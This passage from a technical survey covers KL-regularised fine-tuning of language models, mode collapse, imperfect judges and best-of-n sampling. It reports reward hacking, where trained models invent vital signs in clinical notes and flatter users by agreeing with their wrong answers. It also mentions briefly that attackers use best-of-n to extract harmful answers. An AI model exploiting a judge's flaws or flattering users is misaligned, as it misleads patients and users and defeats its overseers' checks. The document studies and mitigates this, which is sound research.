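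Matching all of q may also take more data than finding the best answer. To bring the error below epsilon when learning from a fixed set of comparisons, earlier guarantees for matching q need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/epsilon. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that a number proportional to log(1/epsilon) is enough to identify the best answer, provided it leads every alternative by a fixed margin.

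### Penalty weights in current practice

Xiong and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1 (beta = 10) in 2023. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a weight of 0.001 (beta = 1,000) as commonly used.

Whether that difference matters depends on the score. Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, the answer to a maths problem and returns 1 or 0. If p solves a problem 1% of the time, beta = 10 puts 99.6% of q on correct answers, so raising beta further changes little. The distribution p(x|E), where E is the set of correct answers, is 4.6 nats from p, so at a weight of 0.001 the penalty is 0.0046 points. Its main remaining effect is to favour, very weakly, keeping correct answers in the proportions p gives them.

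The traditional reasons for keeping a KL penalty are that it keeps the model's outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate and that it preserves variety. The first reason is weaker when a program checks answers in place of a reward model. *SAGE*, a 2026 method for training reasoning models, still keeps the penalty because removing it can let models exploit flaws in the reward. But it changes the reference model, on the grounds that the ordinary penalty can concentrate learning on strategies that already dominate.

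*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty confines the model to outputs that p already produces. Its method, RAPO, penalises KL(p||m) instead of KL(m||p) and reweights the reference model.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) keeps a corrected penalty but periodically updates the reference model. It reports accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on two sets of competition maths problems. DAPO, a 2025 method, drops the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Updating the reference loosens the penalty over time. If every round reached its optimum and that optimum became the next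 reference, k rounds would give a tilt of strength k times beta relative to the original p.

### Loss of diversity

Rafailov and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, credited the penalty with preventing collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a weaker result. If the original model p gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimal model q, which therefore can't be deterministic. But the proof holds even if some of those probabilities are as small as 10^-43, so q could still put almost all its probability on a few answers.

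GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ask what a model would produce if training were perfect. If two answers are equally likely under p and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other at beta = 100, and more than 10^43 times as likely at beta = 1,000. If a reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, a strong tilt will keep only one of them.

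Two correct answers that both score 1 keep the same relative odds as under p at every beta, however weak the penalty. If one started 100 times rarer than the other, it stays 100 times rarer. To become equally likely, it must score log(100)/beta higher than the other, which is 0.046 at beta = 100.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this trade-off in a small simulation with two groups of good outputs. One had a score of 0.75 and a log probability of -4.05 under p, and the other had a score of 1 and a log probability of -5.95. The formula predicts that the preference will switch at beta = 1.9/0.25 = 7.6. The trained model favoured the first group at beta = 6.7 and the second at beta = 10.

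RAPO reverses the direction of the KL penalty. The optimum is then proportional to p(x)/(L - f(x)), where L is a constant above the top score, so equally scored answers still have the same relative odds as under p. Unlike the usual penalty, the reversed one allows top-scoring answers that p never produces.

### Changing the reward to keep good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rare good answers the score advantage they need. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest probability under p. Scores below the threshold stay the same. Every good answer x gets the new score

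f(z) + (1/beta) (log p(z) - log p(x))

Multiplying p(x) by the exponential of beta times this score gives p(z) exp(beta f(z)), which doesn't depend on x, so all good answers are equally likely under the new target. In training, the method picks the anchor z from each batch of sampled answers and adds only two lines of pseudocode.

In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2 and earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of weights for the ordinary penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under p. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers almost equally often.

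In a second test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real chat prompts with one reward model, then evaluated on creative questions with another. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Training reward | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
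| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The reversed-penalty version has the clearest advantage. Standard errors are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer, so on those measures the usual-penalty version is only slightly ahead of the standard algorithms. Neither version improved semantic diversity, which was lower in every trained model than in the starting model.

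The third test was drug design, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them. Across two tasks and two score thresholds, adding MARA to an established method called REINVENT raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%. Two of the four increases were statistically significant. In one of those cases, a measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules formed also fell statistically significantly, from 67 to 59.

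MARA has a drawback in principle. The tilt keeps p's relative probabilities among good answers, which carry information about which answers are natural. MARA's target discards that information above the threshold, so a bizarre answer that the grader wrongly passes gets as much weight as a fluent one. Because there are far more long strings than short ones, a target that is uniform over all passing text could also favour long, odd answers. Training that stops early may never reach this target.

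### Whether the target or the training is at fault

GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse on their project page as the natural result of matching the target correctly. This follows from the formula when the scores are unequal and the tilt is strong. In that case, better training would only make the collapse more complete, so the remedy is to change the score or beta.

The evidence is mixed when scores are equal. In the task with 1 and 2, MARA changed only the rewards, and many runs then kept producing both numbers, so an uneven target probably explains much of the original collapse. But the exact tilt keeps the two numbers' relative odds under p. It would produce only 1s if p almost never produced a 2, but it could never make 2 more likely than 1, so any run that settled on 2 had missed its target.

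*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to how the model is trained. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(m||q), which the paper calls "mode-seeking" because it lets a model concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too restricted to represent the target, and that a flexible model can match q with the divergence in either direction. That is true at the exact optimum, but real training stops short of it. Since losing half of q worsens the objective so little when the tilt is strong, noise in training could easily cause a model to drop answers in the target.

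*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the average-score term in the objective. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's score by the model's current probability of producing it, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their scores.

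The clearest evidence that the training doesn't reach the exact tilt q comes from tests that allow several attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, even as single attempts become more accurate. With a score of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, an exact tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, exp(beta)/Z, which is never less than one, so it can't lower pass@k on any question, whatever the value of k. If pass@k falls on questions that the score grades correctly, the trained model doesn't match q.

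## Fine-tuning against a judge that is wrong about rare outputs

A model that matches q exactly is only as good as the score that defines q. That score often comes from a judge, meaning a reward model or a prompted language model used in place of human experts.

If the judge scores one output gamma points too high, the tilt multiplies that output's relative probability by an extra exp(beta gamma). At beta = 10, an error of half a point gives a factor of 148. Only differences in error matter, because an equal error on every output cancels. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training diffusion models, attributes the harm to pairs that the judge ranks in the wrong order, because the tilt then favours the worse output.

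Overrating a rare output is more dangerous than underrating it. An underrated output becomes rarer still, which usually does little harm, but an overrated one can displace everything else. If bad outputs have total probability epsilon under p and the judge scores them gamma above the rest, they make up half of q once beta gamma reaches log((1 - epsilon)/epsilon), which is about 6.9 when epsilon is 0.001. A check of 100 outputs drawn from p would then probably include no bad ones, so the judge would look accurate. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on the judge's accuracy among the best outputs rather than its overall accuracy.

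### One bad output in a thousand

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model with one good output and K bad ones. The reference model p splits a total probability of epsilon equally among the bad outputs. The true score h and the judge's score j are both 0 for the good output. For each bad output, h is -1 and j is gamma.

Suppose a fraction epsilon = 0.001 of the original model p's outputs are bad, and the judge j scores them gamma = 1 higher than other outputs. Tilting by j with strength beta = 10 then multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^10, or about 22,026, from about 1 in 1,000 to 22 to 1. As a result, 95.7% of the tilted model q_j's outputs are bad, although its KL divergence from p is only 6.4 nats.

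Now an expert supplies true scores for n outputs, and each true score corrects the judge's score for that output only. The theorem assumes that the n outputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It compares two choices, where delta is the allowed probability of failure.

If the labelled outputs come from p, the theorem requires K to be at least 8 log(1/delta), which is 24 for 95% confidence. As long as n is no more than

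(K / (2 epsilon)) log(K / (8 log(1/delta)))

at least 4 log(1/delta) bad outputs remain unlabelled, with probability at least 1 - delta. In the example, this means that 18,384 labels can leave 12 bad outputs uncorrected. Each of those has a weight of 0.44 in the new tilt, against 0.999 for the good output, so the model is still at least 84% bad. The typical result is worse than this guarantee. Those 18,384 draws include about 18 bad outputs, some of them repeats, so around 35 of the 50 stay uncorrected and the model is about 94% bad.

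If the outputs come instead from the envelope, a distribution defined below, then 2(K + 1) log(K/delta) labels are enough to cover every bad output with probability at least 1 - delta. In the example, that is 705 labels, after which about one output in 22 million is bad. This part of the theorem assumes a strong enough tilt, meaning that beta gamma is at least log((1 - epsilon)/epsilon) and that beta times the smaller of 2M and S is at least log(2K), where M and S set the width of the envelope. In the example, beta must therefore be at least 6.9, and the smaller of 2M and S must be at least 0.46.

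The theorem also shows that no other distribution can do much better, since any of them needs on the order of K log K labels. Drawing from p raises this number by a factor of about 1/epsilon. The correction rule is deliberately pessimistic, though, because a real judge can often learn from one labelled mistake to recognise similar ones.

### Choosing which outputs to label

The envelope comes from a bound on regret, which is how far the trained model falls short of the best value of J when J uses the true score. Let r be the corrected score and q_r the tilt it produces. By the first section's identity, the regret is KL(q_r||q_h)/beta. If the labelled outputs come from a distribution rho, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

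regret ≤ (beta/2) C Var_rho(h - r)

The variance measures the error that remains after correction. C is a coverage factor, the largest ratio of a tilted probability to rho(x) over all outputs x and all scores on the straight line from r to h. The proof works by adding up the variance of h - r under each tilt along that line. Each of these variances is at most C times the variance under rho.

With the uncorrected judge and rho = p, the variance in the example is only 0.004, so the judge looks accurate. But C is 957, because tilting makes the bad outputs 957 times as likely. The bound of 19 is loose, since the actual regret is 1.6, but it correctly shows that the problem is coverage.

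Since h is unknown, C is unknown too. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose a set F of plausible scores and define the envelope e(x) as the highest probability that any tilt by a score in F gives to x. Dividing e(x) by its sum over all outputs gives the distribution to sample from. It has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any distribution, and that factor equals the sum. Yuri Shtarkov published the following argument for this in 1987, for data compression. For any rho, the largest value of e(x)/rho(x) is at least its average under rho, and if rho covers every output, that average is the sum of e. The normalised envelope makes the ratio constant, so its largest value equals the sum.

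Their F contains every score that differs from j by a correction with standard deviation at most M under q_j and total range at most S. The envelope then has a closed form:

e(x) = q_j(x) / (q_j(x) + (1 - q_j(x)) exp(-beta s(x)))

s(x) = min(M / sqrt(q_j(x)(1 - q_j(x))), S)

The envelope e(x) is the probability x would have if its score alone rose by s(x), the largest increase F allows. The ratio w(x) = e(x)/q_j(x) is greatest for the outputs that q_j produces least often, so the envelope shifts labels toward them. Computing the envelope requires only the probabilities that the tilted model assigns to its own outputs.

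There are two ways to sample the envelope:

- Rejection sampling draws x from q_j and accepts it with probability exp(-beta S) w(x).
- Fine-tuning adds a bonus of (1/beta) log w(x) to the judge's score. The exact tilt of p by the new score is the normalised envelope.

Rejection sampling takes few draws per accepted sample only when beta S is moderate. In the example, setting M = 1 and S = 2 makes F wide enough to include the true score, but each accepted sample then takes about 9.5 million draws from q_j. Setting M = 0.23 and S = 0.46 reduces this to about three draws. The 705-label guarantee still holds with these smaller values, but the general regret bound does not apply because the true score lies outside F.

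The bonus avoids this drawback, but Dandapanthula and colleagues tested it only on problems small enough to enumerate, and they leave a version for neural language models to future work. Natural-gradient ascent recovered the envelope in all 1,458 runs. With the more common Adam optimiser and sampled gradients, only 81 of 486 runs succeeded at beta = 6.

A simpler plan is to label draws from q_j itself. In the 50-output example, a direct calculation gives about 360 labels for 95% confidence, compared with about 350 from the envelope with S = 2. The simpler plan works almost as well here because the judge overrates all the bad outputs equally, so tilting has already made each of them common.

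The plan fails when some errors are much larger than others. In one simulation, the judge scored four bad outputs at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, and q_j concentrated on the first. Labeling draws from q_j corrected that output, but the regret stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4 without any correction. With 64 envelope labels, the regret fell below 0.2. Correcting the worst error exposes the next, so one could also repeat the simpler plan, but each round needs new labels and another training run.

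The regret bound assumes that both the true score and the corrected score lie in F, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede usually can't be verified. Making F wide enough ensures this but weakens the guarantee. In their experiment with clinical notes, all scores lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1 and any S of at least 2 cover every possibility. But at the settings they used, the coverage factor is at least several hundred million, so the case for the method there rests on the experimental results.

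### Invented vital signs and flattering answers

In that experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "true" scores in place of physicians. For each labelling method, the researchers labelled eight notes, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions to fix its disagreements with those labels. They then trained the note-writer with DPO, using the rewritten judge to rank notes, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

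The judge rewarded invented vital signs. In one transcript, the clinician said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the note listed figures for five vital signs, including a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72. The original judge gave the note 18 out of 18, while the reference model gave it 0.5 out of 1.

| After 128 training updates | Before training | Labels on ordinary notes | Labels on envelope notes |
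|---|---|---|---|
| Quality according to the reference model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness according to the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The quality gap between the two trained versions is 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The damage appeared only later in training. After 32 updates, both versions invented three or more vital signs in 0.5% of notes, but after 64 updates the rate was 15.1% in one and 2.1% in the other. The instructions written from envelope notes gave no credit for vital signs if a note invented any number, while those written from ordinary notes only reduced or capped the credit.

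Labelling notes from q_j, without the envelope's extra step, worked at least as well as using the envelope. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary labels. The notes also averaged about one fewer unsupported claim than the envelope's. The researchers had chosen S so that rejection would accept about 80% of draws, which kept the envelope close to q_j. Of the 24 notes each method selected, 17 were the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence for labelling the optimised model's outputs, but it provides none for the envelope's reweighting.

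The second experiment isolates the effect of the labels. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers computed the tilt exactly instead of training a model. Before tilting, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model with different instructions, and it rewarded agreement with the user. Tilting toward the judge's uncorrected score raised the error rate to 6.4% at beta = 1, 12.6% at beta = 2, 37.7% at beta = 4 and 89.5% at beta = 8.

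At beta = 4, 256 labels reduced the error to 33.5% when the answers came from p, 4.8% when they came from q_j and 2.1% when they came from the envelope. Covering all 116 answers to the 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from q_j and more than 14,000 from p. The envelope beat q_j here, but by much less than either beat sampling from p. The setting matches the theory unusually well, because the researchers built in the judge's flaw and each label corrected exactly one answer.

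### Scores with heavy tails

In the 50-output example, the judge is never wrong by more than two points. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a judge's errors have no limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

A score is heavy-tailed under p if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than exp(-ct) for every positive c. Z is then infinite at every positive beta, so no tilted distribution exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such a score has a finite average under p, there are distributions with arbitrarily small KL divergence from p and arbitrarily high average scores.

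Their construction moves a little probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t^3. Raising the chance of a score above one million from 10^-18 to 10^-5 adds about 15 points to the average and only 0.0003 nats to the penalty. Raising the chance of a score above one billion to 10^-8 also adds about 15 points, but increases the penalty by less than a millionth of a nat. This happens because the penalty grows only with the log of how much likelier an output becomes, while the score grows much faster.

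If true quality is light-tailed, meaning that very high values are at least exponentially rare, a distribution this close to p can't have a noticeably higher average quality. The judge's average score can then rise without limit with barely any gain in true quality. The theorem shows that such distributions exist and score well on the training objective, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow without limit.

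If the judge's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the tilt acts on quality just as it would with a perfect judge. The judge's score is quality plus error, so its exponential splits into a factor for each, and independence lets the tilt act on them separately. Tilting the error adds some divergence from the original model but does not affect quality. If the tails are thin enough for the tilt to exist at every beta, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as beta increases.

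The weakest assumption is that the judge's errors are independent of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the judge makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 when quality lies between -1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. A strong tilt then favours mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and average quality settles near 1 however large beta becomes. The 50-output example is more extreme because every error falls on a bad output.

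Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One was Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal. The best text they found by adversarial search was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about these reward models, although the search covered a tiny part of the space of texts. A score on a finite set of texts has a maximum, so it can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but it can behave as if it were over the range that matters.

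One remedy is to cap the score, and another is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence of order alpha above 1, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The best distribution under this penalty multiplies p by a power of the score's excess over a threshold, and gives outputs below the threshold no probability. At alpha = 2, this is the linear reweighting described in the first section for a chi-squared penalty. For a wide class of heavy-tailed scores, bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the gain in the judge's score, but it doesn't guarantee that true quality improves. Neither remedy would repair the 50-output example, where the error is small and bounded.

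### How much tilting the data can support

Even without extreme scores, optimizing further against an imperfect judge can eventually make a model worse. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge's score kept rising to 72%, while a separate score, used as a proxy for true quality, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the best achievable gain to the amount of preference data behind the judge. In their model, the true scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed. The data consist of N comparisons between pairs of responses, and a random fraction a of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. If the trained model may move at most D nats from p, its average gain, in standard deviations of the true score, is at most

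sqrt(2 min(D, log(1 + 2aN)))

The first limit comes from the normal example in the first section, where raising the average by beta required a KL divergence of beta squared over two. The second arises because N comparisons involve at most 2N responses, of which about 2aN suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other responses. The best of 2aN normal draws is only about sqrt(2 log(2aN)) standard deviations above the average.

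Aouad and colleagues construct data sets and policies that come within a factor of about sqrt(2) of the limit when D and aN are large, and show that noisy preferences don't change the form of the law. They recommend setting D near log(aN), since a smaller value wastes information and a larger one risks exploiting the judge's errors. More data raises the second limit slowly. If every response suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

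To test the law, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed model and optimised against each judge, both by best-of-n and by reweighting the same responses by exp(beta f) to approximate the tilt. They recorded the highest true score each method reached as they varied n or beta.

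| Judge, trained on noiseless preferences | Best-of-n: R² for sqrt(log N) | Tilting: R² for sqrt(log N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The sqrt(log N) law fits both methods almost equally well. Growth proportional to N or sqrt(N) fits far worse, with R² between about 0.5 and 0.8. The evidence for sqrt(log N) over log N is much weaker. For the smallest judge the difference isn't statistically significant, and with noisy preferences log N fits slightly better. For the two larger judges with noiseless preferences, sqrt(log N) fits significantly better.

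The recommended setting of D is less well tested. Reweighting 8,192 samples can't move more than log 8,192, or 9 nats, from the original sample, while the rule allows up to 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons if every response suits every prompt. For 18,384 comparisons, the same rule would allow nearly 10 nats. The theory also treats responses outside the data as average, so it doesn't cover a judge that systematically overrates rare bad outputs. In the 50-output example, 96% of the tilted model's output was bad at 6.4 nats.

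## Drawing n samples and keeping the best

Best-of-n draws n outputs from p and returns the one with the highest score. In the scaling test just described, it did about as well as tilting, and it is far simpler to run because it requires neither training nor knowing Z or the highest possible score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers used best-of-n to produce training examples for the Llama 2 models, and that attackers use it to get harmful answers out of models.

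Exact rejection sampling keeps drawing until it accepts an output, whereas best-of-n stops after n draws and returns the highest-scoring one, even if all n are poor. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that keeps their ranking leaves it unchanged. For example, doubling every score has no effect on best-of-n but doubles the strength of an exponential tilt.

### The distribution and its distance from p

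Let u(x) be the score's percentile as a fraction, meaning the probability that a fresh draw from p scores no higher than x. Suppose scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. All n draws then fall at or below percentile u with probability u^n, and differentiating gives the density of the winner:

best-of-n(x) = p(x) n u(x)^(n-1)

Keeping the best of n samples makes no output more than n times as likely. With n = 10, outputs that score near the very top become about ten times as likely, and the median output becomes about 1/51 as likely.

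Best-of-n is an exact tilt of p toward log u, rather than f, with strength n-1, because u^(n-1) equals exp((n-1) log u). Rejection sampling could produce the same distribution by accepting x with probability u^(n-1), which also takes n draws on average. Unlike best-of-n, though, it would require each output's percentile u.

The KL divergence from p is the average of log(n u^(n-1)) over the winners. The average of log u is -1/n, so

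KL = log n - (n-1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact for language models. Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin with a score of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 - 2^-n, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

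Best-of-n is equivalent to drawing n uniform random numbers, keeping the largest and looking up the output at that percentile. The largest number's distribution has a KL divergence of exactly log n - (n-1)/n nats from uniform. The look-up maps a range of numbers to the same output, and merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

If no single output has probability above delta under p, and no two outputs have the same score, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n-1) delta. For n = 100 and delta of one in a million, this bound is about 0.02 nats. The error becomes large when p often produces the top-scoring output. For the question "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model even when n was about 20.

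Ties make it much worse. Suppose the score is 1 on the one-in-a-million event E from the first section and 0 elsewhere, and best-of-n breaks ties at random.

| n | Chance of returning a member of E | KL by the formula (nats) | True KL (nats) | Equivalent beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 | 0.006 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 12.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 15.1 | 13.8 | 23.8 |

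At n = 1,000 the formula is too high by a factor of 1,000, because selection makes a difference only in the one run in 1,000 where a member of E appears among the samples. The last column exists because best-of-n with a yes-or-no score is a tilt toward f. The winner follows p(x|E) if it is in E and p restricted to the failures otherwise, which is the same mixture that a tilt produces.

Beirami and colleagues compute a better estimate of the divergence from the returned output's probability under p. The estimate tracked the true value closely in their tests, but it assumes that every output has a different score. If E contains many texts, each is improbable on its own, and the estimate would again be close to 5.9 nats.

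### How much score each nat buys

Researchers often compare methods by win rate, the probability that an output scores higher than a fresh draw from p, with ties counting half. This equals the average percentile of the method's outputs relative to draws from p. For best-of-n with continuous scores, the win rate is n/(n+1), because the fresh draw has a 1/(n+1) chance of scoring highest among all n+1 draws.

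Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, a plain filtering method that draws until the score reaches a threshold. If a share w of draws from p passes, the win rate is 1 - w/2 and the divergence is log(1/w). The next table compares both methods with the tilt toward the percentile u, all at a win rate of 90.9%. By the first section's argument, the tilt has the lowest divergence for any given win rate.

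| Method | KL from p (nats) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt toward u, by exact rejection | 1.398 | 11.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.403 | 10 |
| Keep drawing until one is in the top 18% | 1.705 | 5.5 |

Best-of-n is almost optimal here. It moves at most about 0.023 nats further from p than the tilt does, and this gap is largest at n = 3 and then shrinks roughly as 1/(2n^2). Filtering moves further from p than best-of-n but takes about half the draws. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n is better for staying close to p, while filtering is better for raising the score on a fixed computing budget.

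Best-of-n does less well when the score itself matters. If scores under p are standard normal, a tilt that is D nats from p has an average score of sqrt(2D).

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Average score, best-of-n | Average score, tilt with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

At the same divergence, best-of-n gets 92% to 94% of the tilt's gain. The rest of its divergence comes from making the scores more uniform. At n = 1,000 their standard deviation is about 0.35, compared with 1 under the tilt. Exact rejection can't sample this tilt, so a loss of 6% to 8% of the gain is modest.

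A model trained toward the tilt may lose more than that. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) tests a molecule generator that takes the strength of the tilt as an input. At the moderate strengths where the researchers could reliably check it, the model produced only 50% to 54% of the shift in the predicted chemical property that the exact tilt would produce. At stronger settings, best-of-n from the untilted model reached the same shift as the trained model with less divergence from p. This comparison used the formula's upper bound for the best-of-n divergence, and each best-of-n molecule took n times as much computation to generate.

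### Picking softly, or picking n at random

Best-of-n has one setting, n, which controls both the cost and the distance from p. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues separate the two in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). Their method also draws n outputs, but then picks one at random, choosing output i with probability

exp(beta f(x_i)) / (exp(beta f(x_1)) + ... + exp(beta f(x_n)))

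At beta = 0 this returns an ordinary draw from p, and as beta goes to infinity it becomes best-of-n. With beta fixed and n growing, it approaches the tilt q:

KL(q||soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + (M - 1)/n)

M is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight, as in the coin section. The divergence therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate holds in general.

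For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh(beta/2)^2/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 366 draws at beta = 5 and about 55,000 at beta = 10. For the same tilts, rejection sampling needs at most 148 and 22,026 draws on average to produce an exact sample. Soft best-of-n is therefore most useful when the maximum score is unknown or when each answer must use a fixed number of draws. It can also only return samples it has drawn, so a batch of 1,000 is far too small for the tilt that puts half its probability on the one-in-a-million event, where M is about 250,000.

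The paper illustrates the benefit with a model that outputs one of three letters, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has an average score of 0.277 and a divergence of 0.60 nats from p, while the tilt with the same average has a divergence of 0.31 nats. Best-of-5 diverges more because it returns the second letter 54% of the time, despite its low score, since that letter is usually the best one drawn when the third is absent. The tilt leaves the second letter at about 20% and raises the third to 29%. Best-of-n comes close to the tilt only at n of about 50, where it returns the third letter 92% of the time. With enough draws, soft best-of-n can come close at moderate strengths as well.

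Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get a similar effect with one setting. Their Best-of-Poisson method runs best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean mu. For continuous scores, its density relative to p is

(1 + mu u) exp(mu (u - 1))

The second factor is an exponential tilt toward the percentile u, and the first varies slowly at high percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues compared Best-of-Poisson numerically with the tilt toward u that has the same average percentile. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from p was never more than 0.007 nats higher than the tilt's. By the first section's identity, this difference is also the KL divergence from Best-of-Poisson to the tilt. With 10 draws on average, the difference is about 0.0001 nats, compared with 0.005 for best-of-10.

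However, the match is to a tilt toward the score's percentile rather than the raw score. Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to percentiles first and argue that this loses little generality. But the conversion changes the target, because moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile counts the same as moving from the 50th to the 51st, however far apart the original scores are.

### When best-of-n converges to the tilt

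Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that, under strong assumptions, the divergence from best-of-n to the tilt toward f, divided by the number of tokens m, goes to zero as m grows. The tokens must be independent draws from one distribution, the score must be a sum over tokens, and n must equal exp(m delta), where delta is the tilt's KL divergence per token.

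The proof first shows that the best of exp(m delta) sequences has nearly the same token frequencies as the tilt, and therefore nearly the same score per token. The best-of-n distribution is also at most m delta nats from p. By the first section's identity, if a distribution is no further from p than the tilt is, and its average score is s below the tilt's, then it is within beta s nats of the tilt.

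The coin tosses fit these assumptions. The n that matches the 80% coin is 235 million, and the best of that many fair runs is typically only about two heads short of 80. Yang and colleagues also found close agreement in a much smaller case with ten tokens, three possible values per token, and n = 3.

This agreement is per token, so the total divergence between best-of-n and the tilt can still grow. The normal example behaves similarly. At equal average scores, best-of-n's divergence from p exceeds the tilt's by 0.22 nats at n = 10 and 0.66 nats at n = 1,000, but the excess falls from 16% to 11% of best-of-n's divergence.

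The required n is also impractically large for long text. A change of 0.1 nats per token over 1,000 tokens needs exp(100), or more than 10^43, draws. Beirami and colleagues say that applying best-of-n to successive blocks of text instead generally gives a similar balance of score and divergence with a tenth of the draws.

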